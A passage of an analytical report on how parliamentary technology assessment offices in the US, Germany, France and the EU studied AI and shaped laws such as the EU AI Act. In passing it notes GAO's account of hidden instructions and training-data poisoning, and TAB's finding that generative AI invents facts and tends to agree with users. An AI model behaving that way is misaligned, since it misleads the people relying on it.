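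The 1988 Act's most important omission for AI was profiling. Matching checks a fact about a person against another record, whereas profiling picks out people because they resemble a type, as software does when it scores benefit claimants for fraud risk. The Act does not cover profiling within a single set of records, because no matching takes place.

### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and wanted a smaller government, starting with Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies of Sciences and private contractors could all do the same work.

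Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million, abolished 50 of its 190 jobs and moved the rest to the Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee feared that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the transfer did not become law. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

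Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Committee on Science, said in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's defenders pointed to its briefings, testimony and interim papers, such as the 1983 memorandum on automation, though critics in its early years had accused it of producing too many short analyses. Delay was not the problem with computer matching, where the full report came out 28 months before the Act.

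The charge of partisanship did more lasting damage. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of studying whatever interested Senator Ted Kennedy and agreeing with him. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked a paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, saying some of the staff wanted to discredit the project. The same critics judged OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. OTA's director had three analysts review the missile defence paper. They commended it, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

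In his history of the office, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber treats neutrality as a strategy for survival. OTA answered to many committees and both parties, and taking sides would have lost it support, so it avoided recommendations. The strategy worked for two decades. According to an OTA annual report, Ted Stevens, a Republican senator who chaired the board, defended the office's unbiased advice during the budget cuts of the mid-1980s. But a neutral adviser gives no party or industry a strong reason to fight for its budget, and in 1995 Inouye, Houghton and their allies were too few to save it.

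OTA's closure also complicates Koskimaa and Raunio's finding that less influential futures committees survive longer. The office could not delay or amend a bill, and Congress closed it anyway. Having legislators as members may protect a committee better than having little power does, because closing it would take something away from those legislators.

### Technology assessment at GAO

Congress soon learned that the other agencies had not taken over OTA's work, and in 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and face recognition, at the border, and consulted 35 outside experts on the technology and its implications for privacy and civil liberties. The Congressional Research Service counted only 16 GAO technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. Packard had predicted that existing agencies could absorb OTA's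 essential functions, but for nearly 25 years they did so on a much smaller scale.

This was partly because GAO had instructions and small sums from appropriations committees, but no statute giving it the job. In 2004 Senate appropriators said it should carry out only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. Bills that year to give it a permanent role did not pass. GAO's position improved in 2019, when it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which it planned to expand from 49 staff to as many as 140.

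Supporters of OTA wanted to reopen it. The 1972 Act remained in force, so Congress needed only to provide money and appoint a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget included no money for it. That October the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service, and adding a science adviser for Congress who would also do horizon scanning. It did not evaluate the case for reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the office, so he doubted that support for it would last. Members discussed the options at a hearing that December, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2019).

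The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still doubted the old model and disliked its political baggage. Reformers have proposed new names, and the Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) lists "Congressional Office of Technology" and "Center for Scientific and Technical Assessment" among them.

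GAO meanwhile became Congress's main in-house source of technology assessments on AI. In March 2018 it published an assessment of AI in cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and finance, which raised the problem of biased data in decisions about defendants. In February 2020 it issued a two-page brief on deepfakes, which noted that people had so far used them mainly to make pornography without the subject's consent. Both came well before the November 2022 cut-off.

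GAO then published three assessments of generative AI, in June 2024, October 2024 and April 2025. In the second, GAO described how attackers can hide instructions in a model's input or corrupt its training data, and reported that developers knew their models were not fully reliable. The third covered energy and water use as well as unsafe output, privacy, cybersecurity, bias and lack of accountability. GAO cautioned that firm conclusions were difficult because companies withhold key technical information. In 1986 OTA could survey the agencies it was studying, whereas GAO now studies private companies that can decline to answer.

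Congress has used GAO more visibly to check the government's own use of AI. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that 15 of those agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. In 1986, Regan's team had found similar gaps in what agencies knew about their record systems.

GAO's influence on laws about private uses of AI is harder to find. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. GAO had described this harm in a brief five years earlier. But the sponsors built their case on the experiences of teenage victims, and there is no sign that the brief prompted the bill.

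## Germany's and France's parliamentary technology assessment and their AI reports

France's parliament founded its technology assessment office in 1983 and Germany's opened one in 1990, and both have lasted longer than OTA. The Bundestag pays an outside research institute to write its studies, whereas French deputies and senators write the reports themselves. The Bundestag also set up a temporary inquiry commission on AI, with equal numbers of members of parliament and outside experts.

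### How the Bundestag commissions its studies

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, after its German name) since 1990, with two partner organisations since 2013. TAB's analysts are not on the parliamentary payroll. The Bundestag puts the contract out to tender every five years, and the Karlsruhe institute won it again in 2023, according to TAB's review of that year. Dissatisfied members could change the contractor without abolishing the office.

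Committees and party groups propose subjects for the analysts to study, and a panel of rapporteurs, one member from each party group, chooses among them. According to TAB (2026), the rapporteurs meet monthly and decide by consensus, from choosing the subject to accepting the finished report. Consensus helps protect the office from the charge of partisanship that damaged OTA, because every party has approved every study. It probably also discourages conclusions that any one party would reject.

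The process stalls when there are no rapporteurs. After the early election of February 2025, the new research committee first met in May, and the monthly meetings did not resume until September. The rapporteurs then had to work through several finished reports awaiting acceptance.

TAB had named some AI risks at least two years before the November 2022 cut-off, when ChatGPT was released. In 2017 it examined social bots, programs that pose as people on social media and can manipulate debate there. In November 2020 it published an overview of how algorithmic decisions can discriminate. Both warnings described how the harm could arise and whom it could affect.

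### The inquiry commission of 2018 to 2020

The Bundestag's largest effort on AI took place outside TAB. In June 2018 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Because the party groups nominate the experts, the experts' disagreements tend to follow party lines. The commission and its working groups held 94 meetings and delivered a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020.

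The commission's first three working groups dealt with AI in the economy, the state and health. Three later groups dealt with mobility, the media, and work, education and research.

The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019) summarises the economy group's ideas, which were mostly about promoting AI. Its members wanted better conditions for start-ups, "moonshot" projects, shared pools of high-quality data, and sandboxes for new ideas. A minority objected that the state should support only AI that serves the common good.

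The group on work was more concerned with regulation. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020) noted that only 6 per cent of German companies used AI that year. The group thought AI was changing too quickly, and had too many uses, for legislators to settle everything themselves, so they should set the basic conditions and enable the bodies that make detailed rules to shape how AI is used. This is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, since those bodies can revise their rules more easily than parliament can revise a statute. The advice also came early, when few companies had built their work around AI.

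The commission agreed on many joint recommendations, but its members also attached 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. René Röspel, who led the Social Democrats' work on the commission, said its 38 participants had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, 2020). Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, praised the result as a mammoth work of reference, but a minister looking for a short list of laws to change would have found it harder to use.

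### What the commission could see of general-purpose AI

OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT was later developed, in May 2020, five months before the commission reported. Only selected testers had access at first, but the model attracted attention because it wrote convincing text and handled many tasks without specific training. The commission's group on the economy had summarised its findings in December 2019, and its group on work did so in September 2020.

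GPT-3 also fitted badly into the commission's structure. Its ability to draft news articles, medical letters and job applications made it partly a subject for the groups on media, health and work. Each could examine its own part, but no group was assigned to examine what would happen if one company's model spread through all six areas at once. Chile's AI bill has the same weakness, because its risk levels depend on how someone uses a system.

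Dividing the subject by use had advantages in 2020, when nearly every AI system in German companies and public offices did a single job and the people who understood the risks were doctors, teachers or works councillors. A seventh group on general models would have had little evidence to study, but it might have given the Bundestag work to return to once more evidence was available.

### What became of the recommendations

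The government revised its AI strategy in December 2020, five weeks after the commission reported. The most visible change was an increase in planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025, but the government had already decided on this in its stimulus package that June, so the increase can't be credited to the commission.

A law of June 2021 is closer to the commission's thinking. It gives works councils, which represent a company's employees, the right to consult an outside expert when they must assess the introduction of AI. This strengthens the people who negotiate workplace rules, much as the work group had wanted. The government was already planning to reform works councils, so the commission was at most one of several influences.

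Sandboxes came instead through the EU AI Act, which requires every member state to have at least one. The European Commission proposed the Act six months after the inquiry commission reported. Because it overtook most national plans for AI legislation, German members of parliament were left mainly with questions of enforcement.

### Ten weeks to study ChatGPT

On 10 February 2023, the Bundestag's research committee ordered a study of ChatGPT's impact, with a particular focus on education, from the parliament's permanent technology assessment office, TAB, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). TAB published the study on 21 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

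Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that there was no time to commission reports from outside experts, as TAB normally does. He relied instead on the literature and on two online workshops, one with colleagues in Karlsruhe and one with other members of the European network of technology assessment offices. Because little research on ChatGPT's social effects existed yet, he also drew more than usual on social networks and online media. With few exceptions, he used information up to 24 March.

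Members of the Bundestag already had some direct experience of the subject. The government had answered one member's written question with ChatGPT's help and disclosed this only afterwards.

Albrecht's main concern was false information. A language model writes fluently whether or not its statements are true, and it gives no sources, so readers have trouble checking them. People also tend to accept what a machine produces (automation bias). He warned that as machine-written text spreads, people may trust information less, even when it is correct.

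He described several other risks in similar detail:

- Criminals and propagandists could use the models for spam, more effective phishing and targeted disinformation. Software that detects machine-written text and better media education were not yet effective enough as a defence.
- Biases in the training data could reappear in the answers and reinforce discrimination, which would matter particularly if courts or public offices used the models.
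- People with the skills and money to use the models well would pull further ahead of others.
- Development was concentrating in a few rich companies, while public research institutions were losing importance.
- Once a model has learned from someone's personal data, nobody can easily check, correct or delete what it contains.

The list in his summary leaves out the most extreme risks. In a footnote, Albrecht mentioned the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He grouped it with other public appeals for reflection, noted that their intentions seemed to differ widely, and added two critical responses to it. He did not assess whether the letter's warnings about loss of control were sound.

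He was also cautious about remedies. Because the field was changing so quickly, he raised questions for further discussion rather than options for legislation. He considered it especially urgent to make training data and model behaviour more transparent, find a way to recognise machine-written text, and protect users' data. He asked whether existing law left gaps that the Bundestag should close while it waited for the EU's AI Act, but left the question open.

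The warning was therefore specific about harms but vague about law. It was also late by the common cut-off, though earlier than most parliamentary work on generative AI, and it came when teachers and examiners were only beginning to adapt.

Five days after publication, the research committee discussed the study in a public session. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023) lists seven witnesses, including Albrecht, two representatives of the AI industry's federation, and one from the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. The committee had chosen the subject itself, so there was no bill to amend. The digital committee held a hearing on generative AI four weeks later, as the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records.

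No German law can be traced to the study. Its clearest effect was on TAB itself, which cited the experience as one reason for introducing short studies on urgent subjects alongside its long ones.

### TAB's later work on AI

One of these short studies, completed by the end of 2025, examined deepfakes. TAB looked for gaps in the law and discussed technical, government and civil society responses to misuse. TAB dates the first deepfakes to 2017, and GAO briefed the US Congress on them in early 2020, so the study came years after the problem was known.

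Another dealt with software that analyses data about public employees. It can help managers plan recruitment and training, but it may also discriminate. TAB recommended making the criteria transparent, setting strict ethical limits on the use of data and involving staff councils early. Public employers could still act on this advice before such software became routine.

TAB's horizon scanning is a more promising source of early warnings. It has run since 2013 and produces profiles of about ten pages on emerging subjects. One of the 18 profiles from 2024 and 2025 covered large action models, a kind of AI agent that carries out tasks on websites and in apps. TAB pointed to unresolved questions about privacy, trust and regulation. The profiles are meant to show members where deeper analysis is needed, so they do little on their own to change the law.

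The Bundestag has also commissioned a full study on biotechnology and AI. TAB will examine whether the combination could help biological weapons spread, and how research, regulation and international cooperation could prevent this. Finland's hearings in 2026 did not cover this risk. The German study was still under way in May 2026, so members did not have its conclusions when the digital committee reported on the bill implementing the EU AI Act in June.

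TAB has been cautious about using AI for its own research. It formed a working group to test generative AI and published guidelines for its staff. Its *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* lists opaque reasoning, invented facts and a tendency to agree with the user among the problems. Finland's committee, by contrast, let language models do most of the steps in its 2026 technology assessment.

### France's office and its 2017 report

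France's Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) has 18 deputies and 18 senators. The leadership or a committee of either chamber can ask it to study a subject. The office then appoints rapporteurs from its members, usually from different parties. They hear witnesses, write the report with help from parliamentary staff, and present it to their colleagues for a vote.

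The Senate's economic affairs committee requested OPECST's first AI report on 29 February 2016. The rapporteurs were Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator. The office unanimously adopted their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), on 14 March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release.

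OPECST's *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, English title) treated imminent superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, as one of the myths to be dispelled. De Ganay and Gillot did not count it among the dangers of the short or medium term, and they asked people to be wary of alarmist uses of the idea of AI. Their forecast is hard to check because "medium term" could mean five years or twenty. They also gave members no sign to watch for that should change their minds.

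The two rapporteurs took the nearer-term risks more seriously. They called for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a charter on AI and robotics, and a national institute to lead public debate on ethics. They also warned against restricting research too heavily by law, and preferred European or international rules to French ones. France passed no general AI law in the following years, consistent with their advice.

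### From the office to the Villani report

The office's next contribution came through Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who entered the National Assembly in 2017 and became the office's first vice-president. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe then asked him to lead a government mission on AI. In December 2017 Villani presented his interim findings to his colleagues, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017).

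Villani's final report appeared in March 2018, and the next day President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI plan worth €1.5 billion. When Villani discussed the report with OPECST, its president, Gérard Longuet, reminded the meeting that de Ganay and Gillot had already worked on the subject, according to OPECST's record of the session.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Philippe chose Villani largely for his scientific standing, and the mission heard its own witnesses. Like de Ganay and Gillot, Villani wanted a national body on the ethics of AI, and a pilot committee on digital ethics began work in December 2019. By then two reports had recommended such a body, and the second had the prime minister's backing. The 2017 report may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of Villani's report.

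### The 2024 report on generative AI

In 2023, to mark the office's fortieth anniversary, the leaders of both chambers asked it to study AI again. Such joint requests are rare, according to OPECST's record of the 28 November 2024 meeting where members considered the new report. The office appointed four rapporteurs, two from each chamber. President Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, before they had finished, and only three signed the report: Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, the conservative senator Patrick Chaize and the Socialist senator Corinne Narassiguin.

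Other bodies had already examined many of the same issues. *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), a report to the National Assembly's law committee nine months earlier, had covered personal data and the use of generated content. The government's AI commission had also finished its work, and its chairs had discussed their conclusions with the office in March (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The EU had adopted its AI Act in June.

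Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 others and examined about ten proposals for governing AI worldwide. They made 18 recommendations, five of them for the AI summit that France was to host in Paris in February 2025.

The summary, published in English as SCAI's *Parliamentary report* (2024), opened with an allusion to the *Communist Manifesto*, describing AI as a spectre haunting the world that "fuels irrational anxieties as well as excessive expectations". It argued that specialists understood the technology's outlines fairly well, that AI's spread was still limited, and that it needed democratic control. Its first recommendation for the summit was to abandon an approach centred only on risk, and its second was to place global governance of AI under the United Nations.

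The rapporteurs' word "irrational" was too sweeping for fears about AI, though they had a fair point about expectations, since public debate in those years swung between predictions of miracles and catastrophe. In November 2023 France, 27 other countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Legislators could reasonably question how likely such harm was, but they still needed to know which tests might reveal it and who should have the power to act on the results.

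The summit had a broader agenda than its predecessors, which had concentrated on safety. The government had planned a summit for "action" on AI before the rapporteurs reported, so the office's recommendation supported a course France had already chosen.

The office continued to follow AI in its 2025–26 session, when Sabatou and Narassiguin led a discussion of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and world models, which learn how an environment behaves. OPECST's record of the introduction to the discussion includes an admission that some developments were arriving faster than members had imagined. This is a more useful response to uncertainty than the confident tone of the 2024 summary, because it gives members a reason to check their earlier judgments.

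### Outside analysts or members as authors

The four main reports differ greatly in how long they took and when they appeared.

| Report | Authors | Time from request to report | Timing relative to ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, 2017 | Two members | About 12 months | 68 months before |
| Inquiry commission, 2020 | 19 members and 19 experts | 28 months | 25 months before |
| TAB, 2023 | One analyst, with help from colleagues | 10 weeks | Under 5 months after |
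| OPECST, 2024 | Three members | About 16 months | 24 months after |

TAB normally takes much longer than these ten weeks to complete a full study, but its analysts can set other work aside when a committee is in a hurry. A French rapporteur, by contrast, also has to vote, attend other committees and look after a constituency, and may lose the seat before finishing the report.

Analysts and members also reach different kinds of conclusion. Albrecht needed a text that every party group could accept, and he ended with questions. De Ganay and Gillot told the country what to fear and what not to. Members have a mandate to make such judgments, and a clear position gives colleagues something to support or oppose. But a parliamentary office's verdict carries scientific authority that the members may not have earned. The French rapporteurs twice offered reassurance about extreme risks, whereas the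 Bundestag asked TAB to study one such risk, the spread of biological weapons.

Members of parliament have better access to power than TAB's analysts, none of whom could have received a mission from the prime minister as Villani did. Pierre Ouzoulias, a Communist senator, is a more recent example. He belongs to both OPECST and the Senate's culture committee, where he and two other senators wrote *L'intelligence artificielle (IA) et la création* (Evren, Darcos and Ouzoulias, 2025), on AI and creative work. That December the three joined colleagues in proposing a bill under which courts would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if there were signs that it had. The bill came from the culture committee's inquiry, not OPECST's, but it shows how a member can use what he learns in one body in his work for another.

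Germany's inquiry commission combined both kinds of author and gave 19 members an unusually thorough education in AI over two years, but its weakness was that it was temporary. The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia has since set up its own inquiry commission on AI, which will also dissolve after finishing its report. That commission invited comments on start-ups and industry for a hearing in January 2026, according to DGB NRW's *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* (2026), a trade union submission.

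A permanent office can return to a subject, but its findings must also reach the committee that handles the bill. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) is the digital committee's report on the bill that implements the EU AI Act in Germany. TAB answers to the research committee, so its findings can influence such a bill only if members of the digital committee seek them out or their party colleagues pass them on.

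## The European Parliament's foresight panel and the EU AI Act

The European Parliament, which has had a foresight panel since 1987, helped make the EU AI Act, the law that Finland, Germany and Ireland all drafted bills to implement. Unlike Chilean senators, members of the Parliament can't introduce bills. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each proposal, and the Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend it until they agree on one text. A foresight body in the Parliament can therefore influence a law by persuading the Commission before it drafts or by giving members ideas for amendments afterwards.

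### The panel, its AI centre and the special committee

According to EPTA, the panel originated in a report that the Parliament adopted in October 1985. After a short pilot project, the Science and Technology Options Assessment programme (STOA) began in 1987, according to Wennrich's *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament*. The panel is now called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology but is still abbreviated STOA. It has 27 members of the Parliament, nominated by 11 committees, who decide on its activities, according to EPTA's *European Parliament*. Its staff belong to the Parliament's research service, and outside experts contribute to the studies. In October 2024 the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, as its chair, according to Filote and Furman (2024).

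STOA's members also sit on the 11 committees that nominated them, so a finding on AI can reach the committee handling the bill through a shared member. This is an advantage over Germany's arrangement, where TAB answers to a single committee.

In December 2019 the panel set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence to commission studies and hold public events. The Parliament also formed a temporary Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which started work in September 2020. Its tasks were to study AI's effects on the EU economy, analyse other countries' approaches to it and propose a way forward (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*). AIDA could put a resolution to the full Parliament, but the committees on the internal market and civil liberties led the work on the AI Act.

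### The 2016 study of robots

STOA's best-documented contribution began when the legal affairs committee requested a foresight study to inform its working group on robots, which it had set up in 2015 under Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. The study looked ahead to 2050 and covered cyber-physical systems, meaning networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world (self-driving cars, for example). *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study's three phases.

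The researchers first scanned technical developments in seven areas, including health care, farming, transport and security. Technical experts and social scientists then wrote scenarios to explore what might go wrong. In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the team started from a possible future problem and worked back to the laws that legislators might need to change. According to European Sources Online, a briefing for members presented the results for seven policy areas and listed the issues, the responsible committees and the laws to review.

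Backcasting deals with a weakness in much foresight work, which is that legislators can't tell from a warning which law to amend. Finland's Committee for the Future, by contrast, reduced its experts' specific warnings in 2026 to a request that the government prepare better. STOA's study was also early, appearing more than six years before ChatGPT, but it was about machines that act in the physical world. Van Woensel and colleagues illustrate its concerns with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied child to school, and ask who would be liable if the car crashed.

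### What the robotics resolution took from the study

Delvaux completed her draft on 31 May 2016, a month before the research service announced the study. The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) does not list the study among its opening sources, but the resolution that members adopted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), cites it. Members also credited STOA's staff with helping to draw up the resolution's annexed charter, which contained a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

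The resolution cites the study, which is unusual, since the panel says that legislation seldom names its sources. The citation doesn't show which clauses the study influenced. Delvaux's draft already included the charter, so the staff probably helped while the study was still under way. If so, their conversations with the working group mattered more than the published text.

Members removed Delvaux's warning about the loss of human control. Her draft said that within a few decades AI might surpass human intellect in a way that could threaten people's ability to control it, and even "to ensure the survival of the species". The adopted version said only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Members added that people must have control over intelligent machines at all times, and asked for research into long-term risks. Neither version explained how control might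 fail or what a developer should have to prove, so legislators could have done little with Delvaux's warning, although it came six and a half years before ChatGPT.

Members weakened other parts too. Delvaux had wanted governments to seriously consider a basic income in case robots replaced workers, but the adopted text asked the Commission to analyse scenarios for social security. Her call to create a European agency for robotics and AI became a request to consider creating one.

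The Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members used their right to request legislation, which obliges the Commission to propose a law or explain its refusal, as EUbusiness reported. They wanted a law covering the legal questions that robotics and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years.

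### The dispute over electronic persons

Delvaux began with liability. Under the EU's product liability rules, a person injured by a robot had to prove the damage and a manufacturing defect. Other rules required the victim to identify someone who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A robot that learns from experience might injure people even though nobody had built it badly or used it carelessly, and then nobody would have to pay compensation.

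Her draft called it increasingly urgent to settle whether robots should have their own legal status. The adopted resolution kept the idea as the last of six options for the Commission to examine. Under that option, the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Members wrote that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

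The proposal had a precedent in company law, where companies are already legal persons that can own money and be sued. If a robot had the same status and an insurance fund behind it, a victim could claim compensation from the robot without proving whether the programmer, the owner or the person who trained it was at fault.

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, rejected legal personhood for autonomous robots in *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. She argued that a legal person either is a human being or has human beings acting behind it, whereas an autonomous robot would have neither a will of its own nor anyone directing it. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics also opposed the proposal in an April 2018 open letter to the European Commission, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers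 avoid responsibility.

The critics of legal personhood for robots had the stronger case, because a robot that owns nothing can't compensate a victim. If manufacturers and owners pay into a fund, the victim could claim from it directly, and the robot's personhood would add nothing. Personhood might even do harm if it shielded a manufacturer from the cost of a dangerous design. The other options in the 2017 resolution, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, would have solved most of the problem without it.

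The Parliament later adopted this view. In its October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. In 2022 it supported strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI and, in other cases, a presumption that the operator was at fault. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that September but withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, addresses part of the problem Delvaux raised by treating software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, nearly ten years after Delvaux's resolution.

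### From the resolution to the Commission's proposal

Carlos Moedas, then the commissioner for research, called Delvaux's report crucial and agreed that Europe needed a coherent approach, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission nevertheless developed its own approach, publishing an AI strategy in 2018 and appointing an expert group, which issued ethics guidelines in 2019. The Commission published a white paper with options for regulation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

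| Earlier text | Later text | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| STOA's robotics study, 2016 | Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | Members cite the study and thank STOA's staff for help |
| Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | Commission's white paper, 2020 | The resolution came first, but the Commission built mainly on its own strategy and expert group |
| Commission's white paper, 2020 | Proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | The Commission presents the white paper as a step towards the proposal |
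| Parliament's ethics resolution, October 2020 | Proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | The Commission cites the resolution as a specific request from the Parliament |

The Parliament's own history of the Act supports this reading. The *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which AIDA wrote for the Parliament, traces the Act to the Commission's 2018 strategy and the white paper. It lists the robotics resolution among its sources but leaves it out of that account, although members had every reason to claim the credit if they thought they deserved it.

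If STOA influenced the Act, it most plausibly did so through the ethics resolution. Members listed several of the panel's studies and the robotics resolution among the ethics resolution's sources, and the Commission then cited the ethics resolution in the Act's opening recitals. These citations are weak evidence of influence. By October 2020 the Commission had already published its options for a law, so the resolution at most strengthened a decision that the Commission was close to taking.

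Some requests in Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution resemble parts of the Act. Members wanted a register of advanced robots and a "black box" to record how each robot reached its decisions, and the Act requires a database of high-risk systems and automatic logs. The Commission could have arrived at both ideas without the resolution, since aircraft have long had registers and flight recorders.

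### A law arranged by intended use

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing loan applications, and required providers of those systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. It set transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfakes, and left other uses largely free of new rules.

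This method does not suit large language models, which have no single purpose, and Chile's bill later inherited the problem. A developer could offer such a model for general use without entering the high-risk category, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on top of it would become the provider of a high-risk system. That company would have to answer for the model's biases without knowing how the developer had trained it. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI that would have corrected this.

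OpenAI had published GPT-3 eleven months before the AI Act was proposed, so anyone who followed the field could see the gap. Germany's inquiry commission, however, had also missed the model's significance.

### What AIDA and STOA had said by May 2022

AIDA had a better opportunity than the German commission. Its rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, presented the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* in November 2021, when the AI Act proposal was already public and GPT-3 was 18 months old. The committee adopted the final report on 22 March 2022. The full Parliament approved the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to its *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*.

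AIDA's members described how machine learning lets campaigners use personal data to send voters personalised, convincing messages, and how deepfakes cast doubt on all digital content. They condemned AI surveillance of employees without their consent or knowledge. They also warned that people may trust a machine more than their own judgment, and that human supervision doesn't always help. These warnings came seven months before ChatGPT, but a year after the Commission had settled the structure of its proposal. The committee also asked the Commission to consider an initiative on neurorights, listing the same five rights that Rafael Yuste had promoted in Chile.

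AIDA's description of the technology was out of date. Members wrote that AI "can still only solve clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches" and gave chess and image recognition as examples. They called general AI a hypothetical concept and doubted that it could ever exist. Their scepticism had a reasonable basis, since speculation could distract attention from racial and sexual discrimination by existing systems. But AIDA's two categories, narrow tools and superintelligence, did not cover a model that could draft a contract, write software and summarise a medical article.

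The committee's members concluded that the danger usually lay in the area of application rather than the technology itself, and that regulation should classify a system as high-risk based on its concrete use. None of their recommendations concerned general-purpose or language models. They noticed that AI models were becoming much more expensive to train, but treated this as a problem of university funding.

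AIDA warned that legislators often have to catch up with technology and so prefer to regulate uses already on the market, but it made the same mistake. It recommended flexible, technology-neutral law, which doesn't require anyone to examine a particular new kind of system.

STOA did no better on general-purpose models. AIDA listed more than a dozen studies from the Parliament's research service, many of them STOA's. They covered topics such as data protection, workplace monitoring and deepfakes (in a July 2021 study, 16 months before ChatGPT's release), but none was mainly about general-purpose models.

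AIDA's most lasting effect was probably on its members. Its chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. He had already spent more than a year in hearings on AI, more preparation than most negotiators have when they start work on a bill.

### Who raised general-purpose AI first

The earliest documented warning about the gap came from outside the institutions, in the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, commented on the proposal. One of its examples was GPT-3, which often produced sentences linking Muslims with bombs and murder, according to the *Literature note on Future of Life*. By March 2022, general-purpose systems headed the list in the institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022).

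Member states responded before the Parliament did. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise text with the first article on general-purpose AI. The article mostly exempted such systems, since putting one on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, objected that this left the harms of these systems unaddressed. France, which took over the chair in January 2022, proposed substantive duties in May for general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses.

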